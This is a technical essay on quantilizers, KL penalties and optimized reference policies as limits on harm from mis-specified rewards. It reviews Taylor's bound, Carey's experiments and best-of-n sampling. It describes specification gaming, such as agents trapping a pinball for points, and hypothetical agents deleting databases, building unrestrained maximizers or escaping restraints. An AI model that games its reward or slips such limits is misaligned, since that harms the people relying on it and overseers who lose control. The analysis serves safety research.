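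### Schizophrenia and the limits of capacity

Gershman and Lai asked whether people with schizophrenia make a different trade-off or make the same trade-off badly. They reanalysed an experiment in which 49 patients and 36 healthy controls had to learn which of three responses was correct for each of two to six images. The patients had lower policy complexity on average and fell further below the theoretical frontier. But both groups lay on essentially the same empirical curve, so a patient and a control with the same policy complexity earned about the same reward. The BIC also favoured a single curve over separate ones.

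Gershman and Lai suggest that apparent insensitivity to reward in schizophrenia may partly reflect how much mental effort a person chooses to spend. The data don't show whether patients were unwilling to use more information or unable to. They also don't show that either group optimized its trade-off well, since both fell short of the frontier, especially at low complexity. In Gershman and Lai's model, people who adjust their policy too quickly can end up with a poor one. But the model learned more slowly than the participants, so it doesn't fully account for their behaviour.

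This study gives only weak evidence for a self-chosen reference. When Gershman and Lai fitted their model, the reference for most participants hardly moved from its uniform starting point, so a penalty towards the marginal policy was nearly the same as a penalty towards a fixed uniform policy. Removing the penalty from the model's value estimates made the fit decisively worse. That supports a penalty for departing from some reference, but the person may not have optimized that reference.

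The experiment could not show whether people have a fixed capacity or apply a fixed penalty per nat of policy complexity. Policy complexity stayed roughly constant as the number of images increased, which suggests a fixed capacity. But a model with a constant penalty weight fitted better than one that adjusted the weight to meet a capacity limit. The two explanations made nearly identical predictions because, at the levels of complexity people reached, the best weight was almost the same for every number of images.

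### Mice and dopamine

*Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* (Gershman and Lak, 2024) analyzes data from five mice, recorded over 55 sessions for an earlier study. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to report the side. Fainter patterns were harder to locate. In each block of trials, a correct answer on one side earned twice as much water as on the other. The mice came close to the frontier, with a median shortfall of 3.1%. A few sessions appeared to lie above it, which is impossible and reflects noise in the estimates of policy complexity.

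Low-complexity policies should favour the side the mouse chose more often overall, particularly when the pattern is faint. Removing this bias from the model, which leaves a uniform reference, raised the BIC by 378, a large difference for a single term. However, Gershman and Lak estimated the bias from the same sessions, so any steady preference for one side would have improved the fit, whatever caused it.

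They also looked for the penalty in the brain. Dopamine neurons typically respond to the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. If the brain learns with an information penalty, this signal should also subtract the cost of the chosen action:

$$\delta=r-V-\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{m(a)},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $V$ the reward the mouse expected. The last term is large when the mouse takes an action that it usually takes for this pattern but seldom takes overall. As predicted, dopamine responses to the outcome were weaker on these trials, even after Gershman and Lak accounted for the amount of water and the average reward for that choice. Leaving out the cost term raised the BIC by 228.

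The result fits the theory, but it is a correlation. The cost term is also high when a pattern is easy to see and the mouse can be confident of a reward. If the average reward for a choice doesn't fully capture what the mouse expected, some of the apparent information cost could be ordinary reward expectation.

### Gains for learning algorithms

Researchers in reinforcement learning had a more practical reason to optimize the reference. Many algorithms give the agent a bonus for choosing randomly, which encourages exploration and is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference. *Soft Q-learning*, which learns the value of each action, and *soft actor-critic*, which trains one network to act and others to estimate values, both do this. In *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization*, Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx (2019) pointed out that a uniform reference may be undesirable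 when some actions are much more important than others. They optimized the reference instead, and according to Leibfried and Grau-Moya, their method significantly outperformed soft Q-learning in Atari games.

Leibfried and Grau-Moya then extended the idea to simulated robots, whose actions are continuous forces on their joints. They compared their algorithm, MIRACLE (mutual-information regularized actor-critic learning), with soft actor-critic, then a leading method. They used eight tasks, from balancing a pendulum to controlling a humanoid, with ten training runs per task. Their two implementations differed only in the reference, so the comparison directly tested the effect of optimizing it.

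MIRACLE consistently did better in the simpler tasks. Results were mixed in the more complex ones. The largest gain was for a four-legged robot called Ant, but performance in one of its ten runs began to drop sharply after 800,000 to 900,000 steps. Leibfried and Grau-Moya also compared the best average score each algorithm reached during training, and MIRACLE clearly won by this measure in five of the eight tasks. This measure ignores any later decline, so it can make unstable training look better. They explain the mixed results by noting that an optimized reference keeps the agent close to its past actions, which helps only if those actions resemble the ones it should learn.

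### The reward in these experiments

The human and mouse studies support optimized references as a description of agents with limited capacity, and the 2019 experiments show that such references can improve an algorithm's performance. None of these studies measured how much harm a wrong reward would cause. Each measured performance by the same reward that the subject or algorithm was trying to earn, whether points, water or a simulator's score. Liu and Gershman's safety key was safe only in that its reward was certain. People pressed it more when they had less time, so if pressing it had caused damage that the points didn't count, shorter deadlines would presumably have led to more damage.

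## What does a fixed trusted base guarantee?

If designers know how much harm a fixed base does on average, they can limit the harm from a wrong reward without knowing what is wrong with it. The limit depends on the *density ratio* $\pi(a\mid s)/b(a\mid s)$, which is how many times likelier an action is under the policy than under the fixed base $b$. If no action is more than ten times likelier, no kind of harm can be more than ten times likelier. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer caps this ratio for every action. A KL penalty instead penalizes the average of the ratio's logarithm, so it constrains rare events much less.

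### How a quantilizer chooses

A *$q$-quantilizer* ranks actions by proxy reward and goes down the list until the actions it has passed have a total probability of $q$ under the base. It then picks one of them at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. If the last action only partly fits within $q$, only that part counts. For a single state,

$$Q(a)=\begin{cases} b(a)/q & \text{above the cut-off,}\\ \text{the remaining probability} & \text{at the cut-off,}\\ 0 & \text{below it.}\end{cases}$$

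Suppose a clerk can answer complaints in four ways, one of which is a promise that the company can't keep. Customers rate this answer highest. When they find out that the promise won't be kept, the company suffers damage equivalent to 4 rating points, but the rating doesn't include this damage.

| Answer | Rating | Clerk (the base) | Quantilizer, $q=0.25$ | KL penalty, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
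| Apology only | 2 | 50% | 0% | 15% |
| Voucher | 3 | 30% | 20% | 24% |
| Replacement | 4 | 15% | 60% | 32% |
| False promise | 5 | 5% | 20% | 29% |
| *Average rating* | | 2.75 | 4.00 | 3.76 |
| *Average hidden cost* | | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.17 |

The top quarter of the clerk's behaviour consists of all the false promises, all the replacements and a sixth of the vouchers. Dividing their probabilities by 0.25 gives the quantilizer's column. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) describes the method as a compromise between imitation and optimization. With $q=1$ the agent copies the base, and as $q$ approaches zero it always takes the highest-rated action that the base ever takes.

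### The bound on hidden cost

The quantilizer makes false promises four times as often as the clerk. It could not make them more often than that, because the definition implies $Q(a)\le b(a)/q$ for every action. Now let $c(a)\ge 0$ be a *hidden cost*, meaning any harm that the proxy reward leaves out. Then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \sum_a \frac{b(a)}{q}\,c(a)\ =\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_a b(a)\,c(a).$$

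The expected hidden cost is therefore at most $1/q$ times its value under the base. As MIRI explained when it announced Taylor's paper, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

The proxy reward determines which actions rank highest, but the proof doesn't use it. In the example, the ratings put the worst answer first, and the hidden cost reaches the bound exactly, at four times the clerk's 0.20. The bound would also hold if the ratings were random. Designers do need to estimate the base's expected cost, since a hundred times that cost may be acceptable if it is small but probably isn't if it is large.

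If the base depends on the state, as in RLHF, the inequality holds in each state and therefore on average over states. A long series of decisions is a harder case, because the ratios can multiply.

The bound also covers harm from actions that the agent stops taking. With the exponential formula, a fixed base never removes an action completely, but a quantilizer removes everything below its cut-off. In the example, the quantilizer never gives a plain apology. If an apology were the only harmless answer, the clerk would do harm half the time and the quantilizer would do harm every time, which is twice as often and still within the bound.

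An agent can also do harm by building a second agent. If it only has to reach a satisfactory reward, it might build an agent that maximizes reward without restraint. MIRI notes that a quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation is very unusual in the base. If the people whose behaviour makes up the base would build a maximizer in one case in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so in at most one case in 10,000. But *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve the quantilizing method when it improves itself or builds new agents, so the cap may not extend to what those agents do.

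### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal if designers know only that the hidden cost is never negative and that its average under the base is at most $k$. Carey gives the full proof, which has two steps.

For any policy $S$, the designers can't rule out that all the hidden cost comes from the action $a^*$ whose probability $S$ has raised by the largest factor. If that action costs $k/b(a^*)$, the average cost is $k$ under the base and $k\,S(a^*)/b(a^*)$ under $S$. A policy's worst-case cost is therefore $k$ times its largest density ratio, and it has no limit if the policy ever takes an action that the base never takes.

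Second, suppose the designers will accept a worst-case cost of $k/q$. The policy must then satisfy $S(a)\le b(a)/q$ for every action. The quantilizer earns as much proxy reward as possible within these caps by giving the highest-rated action as much probability as its cap allows, then doing the same for the next highest, until no probability is left.

The KL-penalized policy in the table makes false promises 5.86 times as often as the clerk and earns an average rating of 3.76. A quantilizer with the same largest ratio ($q\approx 0.17$) would earn 4.29. But the KL-penalized policy diverges from the clerk by only 0.53 nats, compared with 1.61 for that quantilizer. Each policy is the best possible under its own measure of departure, and the hidden-cost bound depends on the largest ratio.

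The first step of the proof also rules out a simpler approach. Carey found that the published algorithms for combining imitation with reward maximization all used a weighted sum of the two. Suppose an agent always picks the single action with the highest value of $r(a)+\lambda\ln b(a)$. With $\lambda=1$, it would answer every complaint with a replacement. That is a good answer here, but with millions of possible actions, the chosen one may have a tiny base probability and therefore a very large density ratio, $1/b(a)$. A KL penalty includes the same $\ln b(a)$ term but also gives the agent a reason to spread its choices over several actions.

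The theorem does not specify $q$. Carey uses the guaranteed performance, which is the expected proxy reward minus $k/q$. With the clerk's hidden cost of 0.2, copying the clerk guarantees 2.55. The guarantee peaks at 3.25 for $q=0.2$, then falls to 2.50 for $q=0.1$ and 1.00 for $q=0.05$. If the clerk's hidden cost could be as high as 1 point, copying the clerk would give the best guarantee.

All of this assumes that the proxy reward leaves out harms but no benefits. Suppose it also leaves out benefits of up to $B$ per action. Let $k$ now be the base's average cost after subtracting these benefits. Carey shows that the limit on the quantilizer's hidden cost then rises from $k/q$ to $k/q+B(1-q)/q$. If the clerk's hidden harms and benefits cancel out, $k$ is zero, but with $B=4$ and $q=0.25$ the limit is 12 points, because the quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial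 ones. If neither hidden benefits nor hidden harms are limited, only an exact copy of the base has any guarantee. If only the harms are limited, no policy has a better guarantee than the better of pure imitation and pure maximization.

### What a KL budget allows

A quantilizer's log-ratios never exceed $\ln(1/q)$, so its KL divergence from the base doesn't either. For $q=0.01$, this bound is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats. Another policy within 4.6 nats of the base can be far more dangerous than the quantilizer.

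Consider an event with a base probability of one in a million, such as an automated agent deleting a customer database. A 0.01-quantilizer causes it at most once in 10,000 cases. Now take a policy that raises the probability of the event from $\varepsilon$ to $p$ and scales down everything else by a common factor, which is the cheapest way to reach $p$ in terms of KL divergence. Its divergence from the base is

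$$p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, this equals 4.6 nats when $p$ is about 0.38. The event is then about 381,000 times as likely as under the base, a log-ratio of 12.9. The average is lower because it weights this log-ratio by only 0.38, and the log-ratio for everything else is slightly negative. If losing the database costs £1 million, the expected loss is £1 under the base, at most £100 with the quantilizer, and about £381,000 with this policy.

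| Probability under the base | Maximum for a 0.01-quantilizer | Maximum for any policy within 4.6 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 75% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 38% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 25% |

If designers choose a base in which the disaster is a thousand times rarer, it also becomes a thousand times rarer under the quantilizer, but its maximum probability under the KL budget falls only from 38% to 25%. To keep the one-in-a-million event below one in 10,000 with a KL budget alone, designers would need a budget of about 0.0004 nats, which would leave the agent almost no room to improve on the base.

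These are worst cases, and how close an agent comes to them depends on the proxy reward. If all other actions have equal proxy rewards, the KL-penalized policy gives the event a 38% probability only when the event's proxy reward is about $13.3\lambda$ higher than theirs. If no two proxy rewards can differ by that much, the probability can't reach 38%.

### When a KL penalty does cap the ratio

For the optimal KL-penalized policy, the exponential formula gives the density ratio directly:

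$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)}=\frac{e^{r(s,a)/\lambda}}{Z(s)}.$$

Here $Z(s)$ is the average of $e^{r(s,a)/\lambda}$ under the base, so it is at least $e^{r_{\min}/\lambda}$. If the proxy reward always lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, with a range of $R=r_{\max}-r_{\min}$, then

$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)}\ \le\ e^{R/\lambda}.$$

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most $e^{R/\lambda}$ times its value under the base. Like the quantilizer's bound, this bound holds no matter how wrong the proxy reward is, as long as its range is known. Setting $\lambda$ to $R/\ln 100$, or about $0.22R$, gives the same guarantee as a 0.01-quantilizer.

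The true ratio is usually below the cap. In the complaints example, $R=3$ and $\lambda=1$, so the cap is about 20, while the largest ratio is 5.86. Because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, an action's ratio also can't exceed $e^{(r(a)-\bar r)/\lambda}$, where $\bar r$ is the base's average proxy reward. This tighter cap is 9.5 for false promises.

The cap depends on keeping $\lambda$ fixed. If developers adjust $\lambda$ during training to reach a chosen divergence, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some experiments, the cap changes too. In the worst case, their target of 10 nats would allow the probability of a one-in-a-million event to rise to 76%.

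The cap also assumes that training finds the optimal policy. A policy's shortfall on the penalized objective is $\lambda$ times its KL divergence from the optimum, and the probability of a rare event can change by a large factor even when that divergence is small. Suppose the optimal policy causes the event once in 10,000 cases. A policy that falls short of the optimum by $0.01\lambda$ could cause it about once in 270 cases. Developers would hardly notice that shortfall in the training results, so they can't confirm the cap by checking that the objective is close to its best value.

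### RLHF and best-of-n sampling

In RLHF, each action is a whole response, so the cap of $e^{R/\lambda}$ applies to the full response, however many tokens it has, provided that the reward model gives it a single score. The scores have a known range only if the developers impose one, for example by clipping scores above a certain value.

There is a simpler method that caps the ratio without any training. In *best-of-$n$ sampling*, the developer draws $n$ responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. A response can only win if it is among the $n$ drafts. The probability of that is

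$$1-(1-b(a))^n\ \le\ n\,b(a),$$

so no response becomes more than $n$ times likelier, even if the reward model's scores have no limits. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the same probability to bound the method's KL divergence from the base.

Best-of-$n$ therefore has the same cap as a quantilizer with $q=1/n$, but it distributes probability differently. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that if no two responses have the same score, the density ratio is $nF^{n-1}$, where $F$ is the share of the base model's responses that score no higher. With $n=100$, the highest-scoring responses become 100 times likelier, those at the 99th percentile 37 times likelier, and those at the 95th percentile somewhat less likely. A 0.01-quantilizer makes every response in the top 1% exactly 100 times likelier and never returns anything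 else. Best-of-100 returns a response from outside the top 1% 37% of the time, so it achieves less proxy reward under the same cap, as Taylor's theorem implies.

A developer who wants a closer approximation could draw 1,000 responses and pick one at random from the ten best. A given response $a$ appears $1{,}000\,b(a)$ times on average among the drafts, and each copy has at most a one-in-ten chance of selection, so the response's probability is again at most 100 times $b(a)$. Both methods need many drafts when $q$ is small, because the number of drafts has to grow at least in proportion to $1/q$.

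Policies with the same KL divergence from the base can give a rare event very different probabilities. According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ from the base is at most $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, which is 3.6 nats for $n=100$. Best-of-100 raises the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most one in 10,000, while another policy with a divergence of 3.6 nats could raise it to 31%.

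The same paper calls best-of-$n$ a "safer policy" than the base because both its average and its lowest-scoring outcomes are better. But it measures outcomes by the same reward that best-of-$n$ maximizes. If customers rate false promises highest, best-of-$n$ will make more of them and still look safer on this measure.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks where maximizing the proxy reward leads to *specification gaming*, which means scoring well on the stated reward while failing at what the designers wanted:

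- In Mountain Car, the player drives a car out of a valley and should reach the finish quickly. The proxy reward was how far right the car was at each moment, and an agent trained on it stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish.
- In Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot should stay up and move forward. The proxy reward was its average forward lean, and the trained agent leaned forward and fell over.
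- In Video Pinball, the proxy reward was the game's own score. The agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely and collected points. Carey's true reward subtracted a penalty for the time the ball spent there.

The base in each task was human play: 901 recorded attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the attempts by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction $q$, with $q$ set to 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 or 0.01. He trained each version five times from different random seeds and compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the attempts and with a reinforcement-learning agent that maximized the proxy reward.

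The quantilizers beat the maximizing agent on true reward in all three tasks. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better than plain imitation, but those with larger $q$ did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but it outperformed imitation only in Hopper.

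The results also don't follow the theory closely. The guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, because the hidden part of the reward was never positive there, yet quantilizing worked best in Hopper. This is probably because human players who leaned further forward in Hopper also tended to do better, so selecting by the proxy reward picked out good attempts. In Video Pinball, the proxy reward showed no clear trend as $q$ fell, so the networks were apparently not reproducing the better games. One per cent of 380 games is only about four, which is very little to learn from.

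Carey acknowledges that a network trained on a sample of human attempts only approximates a true quantilizer. This seriously limits the guarantee, because a small imitation error can lead to actions that no human would take, which the bound doesn't cover. In Hopper, the agent also used the average of the movements its network predicted for each joint instead of choosing one at random. If half the players bend a joint one way and half the other, the average is a movement that none of them made. The experiments are therefore better evidence that selective imitation reduces specification gaming than that the bound holds in practice.

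### Does the cap cost too much?

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which describes Google DeepMind's research plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) doubt that quantilizers are worth using. They expect the method to reduce performance significantly because it restricts an agent's planning and execution uniformly.

The loss comes from the bound itself, which caps density ratios for successes as well as disasters. If the base solves a problem once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer solves it at most once in 10,000. A policy limited only by the corresponding KL budget could solve it 38% of the time, for the same reason that it could cause the disaster that often. The objection seems right for discoveries or strategies that people almost never produce.

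For other tasks, the loss may be small. If the base succeeds 5% of the time and the proxy reward ranks the successes first, a 0.01-quantilizer always succeeds. As base models improve, this becomes true of more tasks, but designers also have to trust a more capable base. Best-of-$n$ sampling is a familiar way to get better responses from a language model, and it puts a hard cap on every probability ratio to the base. Shah and colleagues don't measure the loss. They acknowledge that nobody has tested most methods of limiting optimization in frontier systems, and call for experiments on how much such methods reduce performance in exchange for safety.

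Taylor's theorem shows that if designers know nothing about the hidden cost except its average under the base, any policy that earns more proxy reward than the quantilizer also has a higher worst-case cost. So removing the restriction only for harmless actions would require knowing which actions are harmless. Shah and colleagues want to gain some of that knowledge through better oversight, and they see limits on optimization as a complement that addresses bad behaviour overseers miss. Taylor suggested a smaller step in the same direction, which MIRI describes as "targeted-impact" quantilization. Designers would specify a restricted domain in which the agent must have a low impact and allow it a larger impact elsewhere.

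A more practical worry is that developers will keep lowering $q$. *Embedded Agency* compares the setting to a knob that seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the complaints example, lowering $q$ from 0.25 to 0.1 raises the average rating from 4.0 to 4.5, but the ratings leave out the damage from false promises. With that damage subtracted, the company's real result falls from 3.2 to 2.5.

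## What protection is lost when the reference is optimized?

A quantilizer's cap on harm holds because the agent cannot change the base distribution it samples from. An agent that optimizes its reference can change it, and if the reference must be the same in every state, it becomes the agent's own average behaviour. The penalty then no longer depends on which distribution the designers trusted.

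### The two parts of the penalty

The marginal policy $m$ is the cheapest reference that does not depend on the state, because any other adds the divergence of $m$ from it to the penalty. For a fixed base $b$ of this kind, the penalty is therefore the mutual information plus that divergence:

$$\sum_s p(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,b\big)=I(S;A)+\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,b).$$

The help desk's KL divergence from the clerk is 0.59 nats, of which 0.37 nats are mutual information and 0.22 nats are the divergence of the desk's average behaviour from the clerk's.

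Sweeney and colleagues state this identity in their review of active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as Bayesian inference. They call $\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,b)$ the *marginal-to-prior slack*. They treat the fixed-base penalty as an upper bound on the mutual information, so for them the slack is the error in the bound, and a policy chosen with a fixed base only approximates the best one.

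The same identity has been used in machine learning to study models that compress each input into a short code and are trained with a KL penalty on codes that depart from a fixed prior. *S2WTM* (2025), a paper on finding topics in text, credits the identity to Hoffman and Johnson (2016) and uses it to explain why too strong a penalty can make a model ignore its input. The penalty includes the mutual information between input and code, so pushing the penalty to zero also pushes the mutual information to zero.

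The slack is the only term on the right-hand side that contains $b$, and optimizing the reference removes it. Calling the slack an error is misleading when the reward may be wrong, because the remaining term, the mutual information, doesn't limit how often the agent takes any action. A policy that uses the same action frequencies in every state has zero mutual information, whatever those frequencies are. A budget for the fixed-base penalty limits both terms, since neither can be negative.

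### An action that is harmful in every state

Suppose an automated agent maintains a company's servers, and its proxy reward counts free disk space but not lost data. In every state, deleting a customer database earns exactly 2 units more than every other action. The base policy, which comes from human administrators, assigns the deletion a probability of one in a million.

An agent that always deletes has zero mutual information between state and action, since its action is the same in every state. Its KL divergence from the base policy, however, is $\ln 10^6\approx 13.8$ nats. With $\lambda=1$ and the fixed base, always deleting would gain 2 units of reward and incur a penalty of 13.8. The best policy multiplies the odds of deletion by $e^2\approx 7.4$, so it deletes with a probability of about 7 in a million.

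With an optimized reference, always deleting gains 2 units and incurs no penalty, so it is the best policy. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm converges to it quickly, even if it starts from the trusted base. In the alternating updates that Leibfried and Grau-Moya analyze, each round's average policy becomes the next round's reference, so the odds of deleting grow by a factor of 7.4 each round.

| Round | Deletion, fixed base | Deletion, optimized reference |
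|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 in a million | 7 in a million |
| 3 | 7 in a million | 0.04% |
| 5 | 7 in a million | 2.2% |
| 6 | 7 in a million | 14% |
| 7 | 7 in a million | 55% |
| 8 | 7 in a million | 90% |
| 10 | 7 in a million | 99.8% |

Raising the penalty weight makes deletion rare when the base is fixed, with a probability of only 1.2 in a million at $\lambda=10$. With an optimized reference, always deleting is the best policy for every positive $\lambda$. At $\lambda=10$ the algorithm takes about 69 rounds instead of 7 to reach even odds of deletion, so someone who stopped it early might believe that the higher weight had helped. The higher weight doesn't help because, as *On Policy Stochasticity in Mutual Information Optimal Control of Linear Systems* (2025) points out, the optimized reference itself changes with the penalty weight. A heavier penalty holds the agent closer to its own average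 policy, whatever that policy is.

The size of the reward advantage doesn't matter either. If deletion earned only 0.01 units more than the alternatives, the agent would still end up always deleting. Only exact zeros in the starting reference are sure to survive, because the algorithm updates probabilities by multiplying them and can increase even a probability of one in a million.

An agent can lose the protection of the base without running the algorithm. Sweeney and colleagues describe agents whose reference is a habit, built from counts of past actions and updated as they act. Under stable conditions, the habit approaches the agent's average behaviour and the slack shrinks to zero. Suppose the server agent starts with a habit taken from the human administrators, weighted as 1,000 past actions, and adds the current probability of each action to that action's count every time it acts. With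 $\lambda=1$, it would be deleting databases half the time after about 6,200 actions. *MIFLOW* (2026), a recent reinforcement-learning method, also learns its reference from the agent's recent behaviour. It is meant to improve learning, but such a reference would have the same weakness if used as a safeguard.

*Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (2025) proposes a version for language models, in which training on human preferences also learns the reference, a distribution over responses that does not depend on the prompt. The penalty is then the mutual information between prompts and responses. If labelers liked compliments, a model could open every answer with the same compliment without adding to this penalty, whereas a penalty toward a fixed original model that seldom opened this way would increase with every such opening.

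### References that can see the state

So far the optimized reference has had to be the same in every state. Suppose it may depend on some part of the state, $c$, like the department in Gottwald and Braun's organizations, and write $m(a\mid c)$ for the agent's average behaviour given $c$. *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (2026) proves the corresponding identity for models that compress their inputs. With states as inputs and actions as outputs, it becomes

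$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\mathrm{ref}(\cdot\mid c)\big)=I(S;A\mid C)+\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(m(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,\mathrm{ref}(\cdot\mid c)\big).$$

Optimizing the reference leaves only the *conditional* mutual information $I(S;A\mid C)$, which measures what the action reveals about the state beyond $c$.

The more information the reference can use, the smaller the remaining penalty. If the help desk's optimized reference uses no information, the desk is penalized for 0.37 nats. If the reference can use a label that marks questions as routine or hard and is right 80% of the time, the desk is penalized for 0.25 nats. If the label is always right, the penalty is zero.

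In RLHF, the reference sees the whole prompt, so the conditional mutual information is zero. The entire penalty is therefore slack, rather than an information cost plus a small correction, and fully optimizing the reference would leave no penalty. An optimized reference constrains the agent only through what the reference is not allowed to see or is too simple to represent.

*Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017) trains a separate policy for each task and penalizes each one for departing from a shared policy, which is itself trained to match the average of the task policies. The shared policy's input includes the situation but not which task the agent is doing, so it learns behaviour that is useful in most tasks, and the penalty carries that behaviour over to the others. In three-dimensional game environments, agents trained this way learned faster and reached better final performance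 than those trained with a standard multitask method.

Teh and colleagues also consider the case of a single task, where no information is hidden from the shared policy. The shared policy becomes identical to the task policy, the penalty falls to zero, and the agent only maximizes reward. To prevent this, they add a bonus for random behaviour, which is equivalent to a penalty toward a fixed uniform reference. They argue that the bonus is also essential with several tasks. If one task is much easier than the rest, the agent may solve it first, and the shared policy and all the task policies can converge on that solution before the agent finds any reward in the other tasks.

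The entropy bonus keeps the agent exploring, but a uniform reference is a poor safeguard unless harmful actions are a small share of the agent's available actions. The probability it assigns to a given harmful action depends on how many other actions there are, and nobody chose it as a trusted policy.

In *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) studied what information to hide from the learned reference, which they call the default policy. They trained simulated bodies, including a four-legged robot and a humanoid, to reach targets, move boxes and collect apples in a maze. The agent received all the information, and the amount given to the default policy varied. In most tasks, the default policy helped most when it received only information about the robot's own body, such as its joint angles. It then learned to walk, and the agent was penalized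 mainly for stopping and turning near a target. When rewards were frequent or the body was simple, a learned default policy made little or no difference.

In another set of experiments, covering 30 tasks with 648 possible actions, an optimized reference that didn't depend on the state clearly beat a uniform one. It learned to move forward about 70% of the time and backward about 10%, which helps an agent explore a maze. The advantage disappeared when the researchers used a smaller, hand-picked set of actions.

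These are good reasons to learn a reference when the reward is right. Galashov and colleagues note that because the default is learned, their objective "does not favor any particular behavior a priori". That is useful in a maze, but if deleting files were a quick way to earn reward in every task, the default would learn to delete files as readily as it learned to walk. They also found that a default from one task speeds up learning in another, so a harmful habit might transfer to new tasks in the same way.

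Optimizing the reference can weaken the penalty on a harmful habit even if the habit is rewarded in only some tasks. *Distill Knowledge in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Optimal-Transport Regularization* (2023) describes Distral's shared policy as roughly the union of the task policies, because it expands to cover whatever any of them does. Suppose the server agent always deletes the database in one of ten equally common tasks and never in the others. The shared policy then gives deletion a probability of 10%. If an agent in one of the other nine tasks also always deleted the database, its penalty would be 2.3 nats, compared with 13.8 nats if the reference were the human administrators' policy.

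*Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) generalizes the idea of hiding information and notes that designers can also limit a learned reference by restricting what its model can represent. In principle, such restrictions could restore some trust. If designers allowed only references that delete the database at most 10 times in a million, the server agent would choose a reference at that limit, and with $\lambda=1$ it would delete the database about 74 times in a million. But the protection would come from the designers' limit, which is a fixed bound on behaviour, like the base itself.

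### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with few bits?

The base may deserve less credit than this. The 13.8 nats for always deleting the database equal 19.9 bits, which is the length of the message needed to pick out a one-in-a-million action in the most efficient code for the base. If a small budget of bits keeps the agent from selecting such an action, any limit on bits might do the same. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* page lists a 2021 post by the pseudonymous writer itaibn0 called "Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output".

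In the post, itaibn0 claims that a $q$-quantilizer does about as well at any goal as a perfect optimizer that has to describe its strategy in $\log_2(1/q)$ bits (6.6 bits for $q=0.01$), give or take a constant number of bits. MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs, and were generally not satisfied with that approach. Therefore, itaibn0 concludes that if quantilizing is only another form of this approach, quantilizing fails too.

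To show that the quantilizer does at least as well, consider the best strategy that can be described in $n$ bits. There are fewer than $2^{n+1}$ descriptions of at most $n$ bits. If the base gives these short descriptions a fair share of its probability, the best strategy has a base probability of at least $2^{-(n+c)}$, for some constant $c$. A quantilizer with $q = 2^{-(n+c)}$ must then pick this strategy or one that scores at least as well.

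For the other direction, suppose a pseudo-random number generator produces a list of strategies sampled from the base. About one in $2^n$ of them belongs to the top $2^{-n}$ of the base, so the optimizer can expect to find one within a small multiple of $2^n$ entries. Specifying its position takes about $n$ bits, and the instruction to run the generator and carry out that entry adds a constant number. This strategy might score below the average of the top group, but a few extra bits let the optimizer choose among several.

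Both directions compare only proxy reward, not hidden costs. The argument also depends on a special base that gives a strategy describable in $n$ bits a probability of around $2^{-n}$. When a commenter asked about this, itaibn0 suggested that it could hold for random behaviour, because one random strategy in $2^n$ might start by typing the $n$-bit strategy into another computer and then shut itself down, so that its later actions made no difference.

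Under this assumption, choosing a description language amounts to choosing a base. Suppose the command that deletes the database takes only 10 bits. The matching base gives deletion a probability of about one in 1,000, so a 0.01-quantilizer might delete the database in up to 10% of cases. An optimizer allowed 10 bits could delete it every time. With the human administrators as the base, the same quantilizer's probability of deleting the database can't exceed one in 10,000, however short the command is.

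A limit on bits offers protection if the bits can only select among samples of trusted behaviour. With 7 bits, an optimizer could choose from 128 fresh samples of what the administrators would do. This best-of-128 sampling can make deletion at most 128 times likelier than it was under the administrators. That bound would not hold if the optimizer could use the same 7 bits to write a program of its own.

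One reply to the post illustrates this with a coffee-making robot. Almost all random motor commands would leave it twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer over random commands would need an extremely small $q$ to be useful. But if people steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer over their behaviour would outperform them. The commenter grants that this quantilizer is technically equivalent to a human imitator that can receive only two bits from a superintelligence, but adds that the two designs might differ in how likely they are to attack their own hardware, since they work differently inside. Another commenter concludes more generally that a quantilizer is safe or capable only relative to its base.

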